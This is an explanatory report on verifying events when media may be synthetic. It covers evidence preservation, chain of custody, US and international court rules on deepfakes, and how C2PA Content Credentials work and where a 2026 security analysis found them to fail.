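# Verifying real-world events when video and images can be synthetic

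## How footage came to settle facts, and what synthetic media changes

Courts, newsrooms, regulators and insurers use video, photographs and sound recordings to establish what happened, such as how many people came to a rally, whether a missile hit a building, or whether a landlord fitted a smoke alarm. Synthetic media are images, video or audio that an AI model has wholly generated or materially altered. Since about 2023, commercial tools have let almost anyone make them cheaply and without special skill. As a result, some recordings show things that never happened, and some people dismiss real recordings as AI-made.

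Courts used security camera recordings long before smartphones existed, but most of those cameras belonged to shops, banks and public authorities. Phones let people caught up in an event film it themselves. In 2011 Syrians began filming atrocities that foreign reporters and observers could not witness because the government had shut them out. *Digital Evidence* (Hamilton and Okeowo, 2025) recounts that Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor, named the practice "user-generated evidence" in 2018. The term covers anything a person records on a personal device that may later serve in legal proceedings. By 2024, according to Just Security, an online law journal, such material had come up in the hearings of South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice and was central to United Nations human rights investigations.

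Such footage matters most when it contradicts an official account. On 20 October 2020, Nigerian security forces opened fire on unarmed protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and a woman known as DJ Switch broadcast it live on Instagram. The army at different times denied being there and denied firing at the protesters, but later withdrew both denials. Hamilton and Okeowo attribute this reversal to the recordings. The government continued to claim that nobody had died. In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. The Department of Homeland Security at first said that Pretti had drawn a gun. DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026) describes phone recordings showing the gun on his belt until an officer removes it, before the shooting.

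Viewers believed footage like this partly because forging a scene took more work and money than filming one. They assumed a forger was unlikely to have the means, and they were usually right. Forgery is old. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) describes a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in which she appears to tear up the US Constitution. In the original she tears up a shooting target. Fact-checkers exposed the fake easily because the original was already circulating widely and the forgery was poor. Good forgeries took work. Around the same time, a New York Times reporter used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt's body, and the result was only semi-realistic. According to Just Security, inventing a whole scene took something like a film studio until image generators brought the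 price down to about $20 a month.

### Authentication and verification

Authentication means establishing that a file is what someone says it is, for example an unaltered recording from a certain camera. Verification means establishing that the event happened at the place and time claimed. The distinction is easy to lose in practice. *Holding the Line*, a Princeton report (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), illustrates it with a photograph of a missile remnant.

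After an Iranian barrage on 23 March 2026, a missile fragment lay in a schoolyard in Peduel, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. The photographer told the story behind a picture of it for the New York Times (Shaar-Yashuv (2026), *A missile fragment in a schoolyard*). Meitar Cohen, a teaching assistant at the school, had sheltered there overnight with her children and heard the explosion. When someone later texted her an image of the fragment, she thought it was an AI fake, but her daughter, a pupil at the school, recognised the place at once.

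This news picture is relatively easy to authenticate. The photographer is known and was there, and Channels TV (2026) carried a picture of the remnant by a second photographer, Maya Levin of the news agency AFP. But even when authenticated, the picture shows only a large piece of metal in a schoolyard, not whose missile it was or when it came down. To find out whose it was, the Times went to Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert at the Middlebury Institute, who identified the remains as those of a Ghadr or Emad, two variants of an Iranian ballistic missile. The evidence for the time was Cohen's account of phone warnings around midnight, then a siren, then a loud explosion.

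A fake image can also circulate about a real event. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, judged a widely shared image of a funeral for Iranian schoolchildren to be fake, but the missile strike on their school reportedly did happen, and Iranian authorities put the dead at 168. Exposing the fake did not settle whether the strike had happened. Some false claims use real images. *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America’s political crisis* (Thompson, Hsu and Myers, 2026) reports that after the Minneapolis shootings, an image supposedly of Pretti in a ruffled pink dress and a tiara drew 1.4 million views. The image showed someone else, and proving that a camera took it would not have corrected the misidentification.

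### Three ways the evidence weakens

On 30 August 2026 President Trump posted an AI-generated video with a caption about Kharg Island, an Iranian island in the Persian Gulf, being "blown to smithereens". Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) found no reports of any such attack, and Walker's *Trump Shares AI Video* (2026) added that it was unclear whether Trump believed the video was real. An invented event of this size is fairly easy to check, since bombing an oil island would leave widespread evidence. Invented details of a real event are harder to check, because confirming that the event happened doesn't show whether the details are real. When Houthi forces attacked Riyadh on 18 November 2026, a fake video of damage to a skyscraper circulated. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) rejected it because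 no established outlet covering the attack had distributed it and two online tools classified it as edited or AI-made.

**An altered recording of a real event.** AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that US senator Dick Durbin displayed on the Senate floor a frame of the Pretti shooting in which one of the agents has no head. His office said that staff had not realised the image was edited. Someone had used an AI tool to sharpen a frame from genuine but blurry footage. Such a tool cannot recover detail that the camera never captured, so it invents plausible detail instead. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* notes that the agent's head and hands vanished, and a leg merged into a gun on the ground. According to AFP, the image led some people to claim that Pretti held a weapon, when verified footage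 shows a phone. Whoever sharpened the frame may have meant only to make it clearer. Altered images like this are hard to deal with because most of the picture is true, but the invented part may be the part in dispute.

**People dismissed a genuine recording as fake.** A video from 13 January 2026 shows Pretti kicking the tail light off a federal vehicle, eleven days before his death. Webworm's *Not AI. Very Real* describes how people online dismissed it as AI-generated, but Mediaite's *BBC Confirms Authenticity of Viral Video* reports that the BBC had authenticated the recording and that several news outlets had confirmed with his family that he was the man in it.

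Chesney and Citron, both law professors, foresaw such dismissals in 2018 and coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling real, incriminating footage a deepfake. *Deep Fakes* argues that this advantage grows with public awareness, because false denials become more believable as people learn that video can be forged. On this argument, a campaign that teaches people to be suspicious of footage will also help the guilty. Experiments have since tried to measure the effect.

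The Minneapolis and Peduel cases suggest that people can doubt real footage even when no one is deliberately lying about it. Cohen had no reason to deny that a missile had landed at her own workplace. When Trump shared a real photograph of the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Thompson and colleagues report, both journalists and ordinary users struggled to tell whether it was real, because much of the public had already seen AI fakes of the arrest. Liars draw on this kind of honest doubt. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, said of the tactic that "you just need to cast doubt."

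### What faking, checking and denying cost

Schellmann and colleagues attribute the problem to a widening gap in how hard it is to fake evidence, check it and dismiss it. Faking is easy and getting easier. Checking takes time, and will probably take more, because the websites, public records and phone voices that reporters used to check against can now be faked too. A reporter who wants an expert's opinion about a missile first has to confirm that the face on the video call is the expert's, and before relying on an organisation's website, she has to confirm that the organisation built it. Dismissing a true report, meanwhile, has become "nearly free", because an accusation of fakery can work even when it is false.

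The Lekki shooting gives a rough idea of how far corroboration could lag behind denial even before generative AI. The government began issuing denials immediately after the shooting. CNN corroborated the protesters' videos 29 days later, partly by tying bullet casings from the scene to the type of weapon the Nigerian military commonly uses. The protesters had the footage from the start but lacked the skills and contacts to defend it, and Hamilton and Okeowo expect cheap synthetic media to make this harder for people in their position.

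It is hard to say how much worse synthetic media has made things. The Princeton report draws on what practitioners told one another at a workshop and does not measure the three effects. Thompson and colleagues compare the Pretti case with the police killing of George Floyd in the same city in 2020. One notable video claiming that Floyd's death was faked got only 100 shares on Facebook, while a probable AI fake of Pretti helping two veterans got a million views in 2026. But shares and views are different measures, and the platforms had cut back their moderation in between, so AI can't account for the whole difference. AI tools also make some of the work easier by helping reporters search large collections of documents and cross-check claims.

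Judges also expect reasons from anyone who claims that footage is fake, whereas people on social media, where most footage first appears, can make the claim without giving any. In a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights, one exhibit was a social media photograph of a Russian soldier, which investigators had used to place his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Two versions of the picture existed, one with a number on the tank behind him and one without. Russia cited the difference, and a faint halo around the man, as signs of possible fakery. The soldier turned out to have replaced the picture on his own profile with the version without the number. In November 2022 the court held that claims of "potential" fakery fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the photograph. Just Security, which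 recounts the case, reported in 2024 that a review of international and domestic case law had found few litigants suggesting that such evidence was AI-generated.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Much of the later work depends on two tools from cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same code. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. So an investigator who downloads a video can compute and record its hash. If a court computes the hash two years later and gets the same 64 characters, the file has not changed since.

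A hash mismatch means much less than a match. When a messaging app compresses a video, it changes the bits and therefore the hash, even though the picture looks the same.

A hash also does not show who computed it, so somebody who replaces the video can replace the hash with a new one that matches. A digital signature deals with this. The signer has two linked keys, both very large numbers, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits both the key and the file. If it does, whoever held the private key signed exactly this file.

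Some camera apps apply these tools at the moment of recording. One of them, eyeWitness, made for documenting human rights abuses, embeds a hash in each photo or video. Just Security described it in 2024 as the only such tool to have proved itself in criminal trials. Content Credentials, an open standard for recording a file's history, rely on signatures. But a valid signature does not show that the key belongs to the person named on it, which a trusted body has to vouch for. Nor does it show that nobody has copied the key or staged the scene. A signing camera at Peduel could have shown that the picture was unchanged since it was taken, but Jeffrey Lewis would still have had to look at the missile.

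### The order of work

An investigator begins by preserving the file, because posts disappear and copies lose data. The investigator then runs the checks that are quick when they work, which are reading any Content Credentials and looking for a watermark, an imperceptible signal in the picture or sound, and a fingerprint, a code that matches the file with known ones. Detectors, programs that judge from the content alone whether AI made it, come later because their answers are less certain. These steps mostly concern authentication. For verification, the investigator has to compare what the file shows with maps, shadows, weather records and witness accounts. Estimating the size of a crowd or checking a landlord's photograph of a smoke alarm takes additional methods. The investigator can then weigh the footage against a denial. People who investigate reports that an AI system has caused harm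 can work in much the same order, and so can regulators and auditors who check AI developers' claims, though much of their evidence consists of logs and test records.

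## Preserving footage so that a court or inquiry can use it

Videos of the Myanmar military's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, began to appear on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter in 2017. Platforms were likely to take many of them down as too graphic, and other recordings existed only on phones that nobody had backed up. As Hamilton and Okeowo recount, WITNESS and a news site called Rohingya Vision set up the Rohingya Genocide Archive to save this material, and WITNESS trained Rohingya people to run it. Their local knowledge prevented mistakes that an outsider could easily have made, such as taking Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung, two separate village tracts, for two spellings of one name. The army had razed some villages, so people who remembered where these had stood went there and sent back the coordinates.

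An archive like this has to keep the files and what people know about them, such as who filmed, where, and how the video reached the archive. A file's chain of custody is the documented record of who held it, when, and what they did to it. Two guides describe how to build one. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley published in its final form in 2022, covers investigations that use public online material. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, wrote its guideline on synthetic media for police forces and offers its procedures as options rather than recommendations. The Berkeley Protocol is more useful for capturing a web page, and the INTERPOL guideline for handling a file afterwards.

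### From the phone to the evidence store

Suppose a woman films a shooting on her phone and sends the video through a messaging app to a cousin, who posts it publicly. An investigator who finds the post should download the video straight away, at the highest quality available, and then try to reach the woman, because the best copy is on her phone. That copy contains metadata that the phone wrote into the file, such as the time, the phone model and often the GPS position. It also reflects how the phone compresses and packages video. An examiner can later compare all this with a test recording from the same model. Magnet Verify, a program INTERPOL mentions, compares a file's internal structure with the normal structure for its type.

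Metadata are easy to lose and can be forged, so the guideline tells investigators to extract them before anyone converts the file and to check them against the file itself. For instance, investigators can work out whether the phone named in the metadata could have recorded sound at the file's bitrate. The original may also contain Content Credentials, which are best read early because reposting often strips them and their certificates can expire.

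The investigator then records the post's full web address, the account name, the account's permanent ID number if the platform uses one (people change their account names), and the times of upload and download. These details help a later examiner check whether the video was online before the event it supposedly shows, which would expose old footage with a new caption. The uploader's identity matters because the cousin can lead the investigator to the woman, who can testify.

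Investigators also need to save the page around the video. The Berkeley Protocol's list of what to collect includes the page's address and source code, an image of the full page, the media files in it and their metadata, surrounding context such as comments, a record of who collected the material and how, and a hash. An examiner can then check the caption and date without relying on the investigator's notes. The Russian soldier photographed at Pavlovka had swapped one version of the photograph for another on his own profile, and a dated capture of the profile from before the swap would have shown that both versions came from him. A copy in an independent web archive is even stronger evidence because the investigator can't alter it, but such archives often fail to save the video.

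The investigator computes the file's hash straight after downloading it. A match at trial can't rule out changes made before the hash was computed, so a hash taken from the woman's phone on the night is stronger evidence than one taken from a post a month later. Giving a copy of the hash to someone outside the investigation addresses the suspicion that the investigator replaced both the file and the hash. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, can serve the same purpose, but INTERPOL considers it reliable only if it is used from the file's creation.

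From then on, everyone who handles the file makes an entry in a log. Under INTERPOL's guideline, each entry gives the person's name, the date and time, the purpose of access and the tools used. The guideline also suggests that a forensic laboratory refuse a file unless it arrives with a verified statement of its source, a complete log and a hash check at every stage. If the hash matched on Monday but not on Thursday, the log shows who had the file in between, and a lawyer can question them.

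Finally, the investigator stores the original where nobody can alter it and works only on copies, because brightening the picture, cropping it or converting it to another format changes the file. With an untouched original, an expert for the other side can repeat every step from the same file. The sharpened frame of the Pretti shooting that reached the US Senate floor was easy to expose because the original footage was available for comparison.

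### When only a reposted clip survives

Often the woman is dead, in hiding or impossible to find, and all that remains is a clip that strangers have copied several times. Platforms usually recompress video and strip most of its metadata. Filming or capturing the screen during playback is worse. INTERPOL explains that it reduces the quality and flattens the traces that distinguish one device from another. An examiner loses the faint noise pattern of the camera's sensor, the original spacing of the complete frames from which the software reconstructs the rest, and the marks of earlier compression. Signs of both tampering and authenticity disappear. Some tests become impossible. One, which looks for edits in a sound recording by examining how finely the recorder measured the signal, requires an uncompressed file and an examiner who knows the recorder, its software and its settings.

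The picture's contents survive much better. A street, a shop sign or a shadow may still be recognisable after five rounds of compression, and other people's videos of the same event may show the same things. So a reposted clip may be verifiable even when nobody can authenticate the file.

INTERPOL's guideline lists missing metadata as a warning sign of manipulation, but not as proof. This sign means very little for a clip from social media, because authentic clips have usually lost their metadata too. The guideline also says that laboratories may exclude files whose history they cannot verify. That policy can work for a police force with its own body cameras, but an inquiry into atrocities in a closed country would lose much of its evidence by following it.

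### What an American court asks

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs authentication. The party offering an item must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that a video is genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard. The woman who filmed the shooting could usually meet it by testifying that the video is hers and shows what she saw.

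A proponent who has preserved footage carefully has another way to authenticate it. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) has let a qualified person certify in writing, normally after comparing hashes, that a copy matches the data on a device, so no technician has to testify to the match in court. The certificate does not show whether the file on the device was itself fake.

Rule 901 lets a witness who knows a voice identify it on a recording, but an honest witness could mistake a cloned voice for the real one. In an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid that INTERPOL cites, listeners judged an AI-generated voice and its real counterpart to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

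### A fake witness in California

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in a California state court. The plaintiffs had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case in their favour without a trial. She suspected that someone had used generative AI to make or alter nine of their exhibits. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists all nine. Two were videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas. The woman in them spoke in a monotone without natural pauses, and her mouth did not match her words. EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, quotes the judge's observation that the picture looped and the face lacked expression. The judge could compare the videos with another exhibit, which appeared to show Haas in a real interaction.

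At a hearing on 12 June 2025, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them. The following month the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits, and Mendones tried to blame Haas for one video. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the metadata counted against her because they indicated an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, and the judge pointed out that Apple's own AI features require iOS 18 and at least an iPhone 15 Pro. The judge noted that this assumed the metadata were true. On 9 September 2025 she ended the plaintiffs' case as a sanction, and TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* adds that in early November she refused to reconsider.

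The judge caught this fake without any new rule, but the video was poorly made. With a better one, she might have had only the metadata and the missing witnesses to go on. Those would still have been some evidence, which is a reason for courts to ask for the original file and for a witness they can question.

Judging by eye can also lead people to mistake real footage for fake. In 2021 Pennsylvania police accused Raffaela Spone of making deepfakes that showed her daughter's cheerleading rivals naked, drinking and vaping. According to INTERPOL, the lead detective relied on a "naked eye" assessment without any forensic analysis, and prosecutors later withdrew the deepfake claims. Investigators took more care with a widely shared racist recording attributed to Eric Eiswert, a school principal in Baltimore. A specialist working for the FBI concluded that AI had generated the speech and that a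 person had then added background noise to make it convincing.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has spent several years on a possible Rule 901(c) for cases like these. Under its May 2026 working draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the challenger does this, the judge would admit the item only if the party offering it showed that it was more likely than not authentic. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial, so that the other party had time to respond.

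Today, the testimony of the woman who filmed the shooting is usually enough. Under the draft, it ordinarily would not be enough once the other side had made its showing, because she might not know that someone had altered the recording. She would do much better with the phone, an early hash and a second person's video.

Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts for the committee, has also proposed a list of facts that could support the challenger's first showing. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, it includes missing or anomalous metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa counts eight kinds of fact, at most two of which concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. Relying on such facts is sensible when a company offers footage from its own cameras and can't explain why the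 original is gone, but it would be harsh on a bystander's clip from social media, which normally lacks both its metadata and its original file for innocent reasons. Because the list alone doesn't settle whether it is unusual for that kind of source to lack these, a judge would have to consider that separately.

Those who want a new rule argue that the old one leaves too much to jurors. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quotes the law professor Rebecca Delfino, who proposed that judges rather than juries should decide authenticity because studies are beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. The draft goes part of the way, since the judge would decide whether to admit a seriously disputed item, but the challenger could still attack it in front of the jury.

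The main argument for waiting is that courts have seen few such disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Brinsa reports that 931 replied, a response rate of 45%, and that only fifteen of them (about 1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the fifteen had seen this happen once.

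The survey counts challenges, though, so it may miss successful fakes that nobody challenged. One judge's answer described a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated audiovisual material from a confidential informant. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the public docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has shown that AI made the material, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to criminal charges without leaving a ruling on authenticity that a researcher could count. The survey also did not cover state courts, where one Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

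Existing rules give judges some protection against baseless claims of fakery. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites a 2019 appeal in which the court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". These rulings deal well with a lawyer who invites the jury to doubt all recordings, but they don't help a judge who faces a good fake and an honest witness who believes it is real.

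So far the committee has refined the draft and held it in reserve. On 15 October 2026 it heard from a panel in Boston. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on provenance or watermarking, and Brinsa treats their view as a prediction rather than proof. If they are right, a file's history will matter more in court than how it looks.

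Holding a draft in reserve saves limited time, because a federal rule change must still go through public comment, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress. On the usual timetable, a rule published for comment in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Image and video generators will have changed a great deal by then, so there is a case for starting early and keeping the wording general.

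### Evidence that comes from an AI system

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that is openly presented as AI output. For example, a prosecutor might offer a facial recognition match through an employee who ran the software but doesn't know how it works. If a human expert had made the same comparison, Rule 702 would require the prosecutor to show that the expert's methods were reliable, but it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies when there is no expert. Rule 707 would apply the same reliability test to the machine's output. The proposal matters for disputed footage because a party could also offer a detector's output, without an expert, as evidence that a video is fake.

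The committee published a first version in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Many objected to the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that litigants were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

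In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the draft to refer to "artificial intelligence" and added a notice requirement. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone had tested the system in conditions like those of the case, whether independent evaluators had access to it, and whether the other side could reproduce its output. If the disputed video is a recompressed clip from social media, this would mean asking for the detector's error rates on such clips.

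Neither proposal is close to becoming law. As of December 2026, the only evidence rules out for public comment are 104 and 902, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), and the comment period runs until 15 February 2027. The change to Rule 902 would add Native American tribes to the governments whose sealed records need no further authentication. The change to Rule 104 would make "more likely than not" the default standard for facts that a judge must settle before admitting evidence, unless the rules provide otherwise, as Rule 901 does. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. In Canada, judges received updated guidance on AI tools and deepfakes in October, according to Mach's *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital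 evidence guidelines* (2026). Guidance is easier to revise than a rule, but it doesn't bind judges in the same way.

### International courts

The International Criminal Court has no equivalent of Rule 901. Article 69(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets judges rule on whether evidence is relevant or admissible after considering, among other things, how much it helps to prove a fact and whether it would prejudice a fair trial. The court has no jury, so there is less reason to keep doubtful material out, and judges often admit a recording and decide how much weight to give it when they reach their verdict. A gap in the chain of custody is therefore more likely to reduce a video's weight than to exclude it.

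Two of the court's best-known cases involving video did not test how well this works. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on social media videos that appeared to show him killing prisoners or ordering others to kill them, but he died before trial. Prosecutors also used video and satellite images against Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, who helped destroy shrines in Timbuktu, but he pleaded guilty.

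Hamilton and Okeowo object to designing preservation mainly around what such judges want, arguing that this moves the work away from the people who film atrocities and towards well-funded organisations abroad. On the night of the Lekki shooting, the activist Feyikemi Abudu urged people on Twitter to gather and save all the footage because "they will change the story in the morning". People followed that kind of advice, but the government still denied the deaths. Hamilton and Okeowo think communities like Abudu's mostly need basic skills, such as searching for earlier copies of an image. Some have said that sophisticated AI-generated reconstructions of an event would hurt them, because their neighbours would trust the evidence less.

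## Reading Content Credentials

An investigator who has secured a good copy of a file can look next for Content Credentials, a signed record of the file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard, formed in 2021 to unite a project led by Adobe with one led by Microsoft and the BBC. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, puts C2PA's membership at more than 400 organisations, and Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony sit on its steering committee. Reading the credentials takes a minute or two, but most files don't have any.

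### From the shutter to the screen

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a damaged apartment block with a camera that supports the standard. The camera creates a manifest, a signed block of statements stored in the image file. A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature (C2PA, 2025).

Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as the camera model or the GPS position. Every manifest must include an actions assertion and a hard binding. The actions assertion lists what happened to the image, in this case that the camera created it. The hard binding ties the manifest to this picture by including a hash of the image file.

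The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the camera signs the claim with its private key. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they update that hash, the hard binding no longer matches its own hash in the claim, and if they update the claim, the signature fails. To make the altered file pass, they would have to sign the new claim with a key that validators, the programs that check manifests, will accept.

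A validator decides whether to accept a signer's public key by checking the certificate in the manifest, in which a certificate authority vouches for that key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check a website's identity. The validator then looks for the authority on a trust list. Since version 2.0 of the standard came out in January 2024, C2PA's own list has covered hardware and software rather than people. The certificate in this example therefore identifies a type of camera, not the photographer. A newspaper that wants to put its name to the picture adds a separate identity statement and signs it under a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, but it doesn't assess the quality of their journalism.

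The camera's clock may be wrong, so the camera can also contact a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed record of the current time. This shows that the picture and its manifest existed by then. A camera without an internet connection can only record the time on its own clock, which the standard treats as untrusted, but someone can add a trusted timestamp later if the certificate hasn't expired.

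Next, a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. This changes the bytes, so the first manifest's hash no longer matches the file. If the editing software supports the standard, it checks the incoming file and then adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits, a reference to the original as an "ingredient", and a record of whether the original passed its checks. In C2PA, an ingredient can be a parent, such as the uncropped photograph, a component, such as a clip inside a longer video, or an input, such as the prompt typed into an image generator.

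The cropped file no longer contains the original bytes, so nobody can recompute the first hash from it. An investigator has to accept the editing software's record that the original passed the hash check, or ask the newspaper for the camera file.

Finally, the newspaper's publishing system makes smaller copies for phones and web pages. Each copy has different bytes, so it needs its own manifest. A reader who opens the page usually won't see the credentials, because browsers don't display them without a plug-in. Without one, she has to download the picture and load it into a validator to read them.

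### What each result means

The best result is "trusted", which C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) defines as an intact credential from a signer on the trust list. For the apartment block, it would mean that a recognised camera or program signed the picture and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature protects. It would not show that a missile hit the building, because a camera will sign a photograph of another photograph, and a newspaper can sign a picture with a mistaken caption. C2PA says that a credential is not a judgement about whether the recorded history is true.

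An image marked "trusted" can still be AI-generated, since OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach credentials to the images their AI models generate. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that a July 2026 crawl of news sites found manifests in 15 images, six of them signed by OpenAI. An investigator therefore has to read the list of actions, not just the badge.

In C2PA's guidance, "valid" means that nobody has tampered with the credential or the picture, but the signer may not be on the trust list. Anyone can make their own certificate and use it to sign a manifest full of false statements, and the manifest will still be valid. Early versions of the standard let such certificates pass as trusted, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and Australian, British and Canadian agencies. C2PA has since fixed this flaw. An unlisted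 signer may still be reputable, since not every company has applied to join the list. An investigator can ask the supposed signer, through a separate channel, to confirm the certificate. The standard lets validators keep a private address book of signers the user has decided to trust in this way.

"Invalid" means that some check failed, often for a routine technical reason. Two of the 15 manifests in IPTC's July crawl failed. One had an expired certificate. The other image had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a content delivery network (a service that delivers copies of a website's images) recompresses the file. An invalid result is weak evidence of forgery, but it is a good reason to find an earlier copy of the image and compare the two.

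The most common result by far is that the validator finds no credential. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly crawl of news publishers, sampled 7,350 images from 477 publishers in November 2026, and only 0.54% of them (about 40) carried one. Because so few published news pictures have a credential, its absence doesn't help much in telling a real picture from a fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". An investigator can sometimes recover a lost manifest through a watermark in the picture.

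Official advice on missing credentials is inconsistent. C2PA tells readers to treat such content "cautiously". The NSA guidance says that a lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may withhold it for privacy or lack the equipment. IPTC hopes that absence will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. That would put people like those who filmed the Lekki shooting on ordinary phones at a disadvantage, and give a government that wanted to deny their footage a new argument. The NSA position is safer for now. But if a ministry signs every photograph it releases, an investigator should ask why a file said to have come straight from the ministry is unsigned.

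### What the 2026 security analysis found

In April 2026, a team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the NSA published the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the system, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026). The team studied version 2.2 of the standard, several validators, and an early version of the programme that certifies products. They also built a formal model of the protocol, a mathematical description that lets software search for ways an attacker could make the two sides believe different things.

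The researchers measured C2PA against five security goals. C2PA claims only two of these, claim integrity (a validator can detect tampering with the credentials) and weak file integrity (it can detect changes to the protected parts of the file). The researchers argue that any such system also needs strong file integrity (detecting a change to any part of the file), timestamp agreement (the camera and the validator agree on the time) and validator consistency (validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict). They concluded that C2PA met none of the five, because an attacker could defeat each one in some circumstances. This does not mean that most credentials are false. They found no fault in the underlying cryptography, only in how C2PA had put it together.

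The failure that affects all five goals is in how C2PA handles stolen or misused keys. When a manufacturer learns that someone has misused a camera's key, it can revoke the certificate, but this only helps if validators check for revocation. C2PA made the check optional, partly to protect privacy. Under the permitted method, a validator asks the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which reveals to the authority what somebody is looking at. The researchers reply that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would reveal much less, but the standard forbids such lists.

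Adam Horshack demonstrated that the Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the certificate. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues loaded a signed fake into two validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, so someone who used only that tool would have had no reason to doubt the file. The other validator, Verifieddit, reported the signature as invalid. Neither tool reported the most important fact about the file, which was that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

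Timestamps can be replaced. The signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. When the researchers changed the timestamp on an image, validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the present moment, so a replacement from one would make a picture look newer, not older. Someone could still use this to pass off a picture of last year's explosion as one from last night. A C2PA timestamp is therefore best read as evidence that the file existed by that date, not as evidence of when the event happened.

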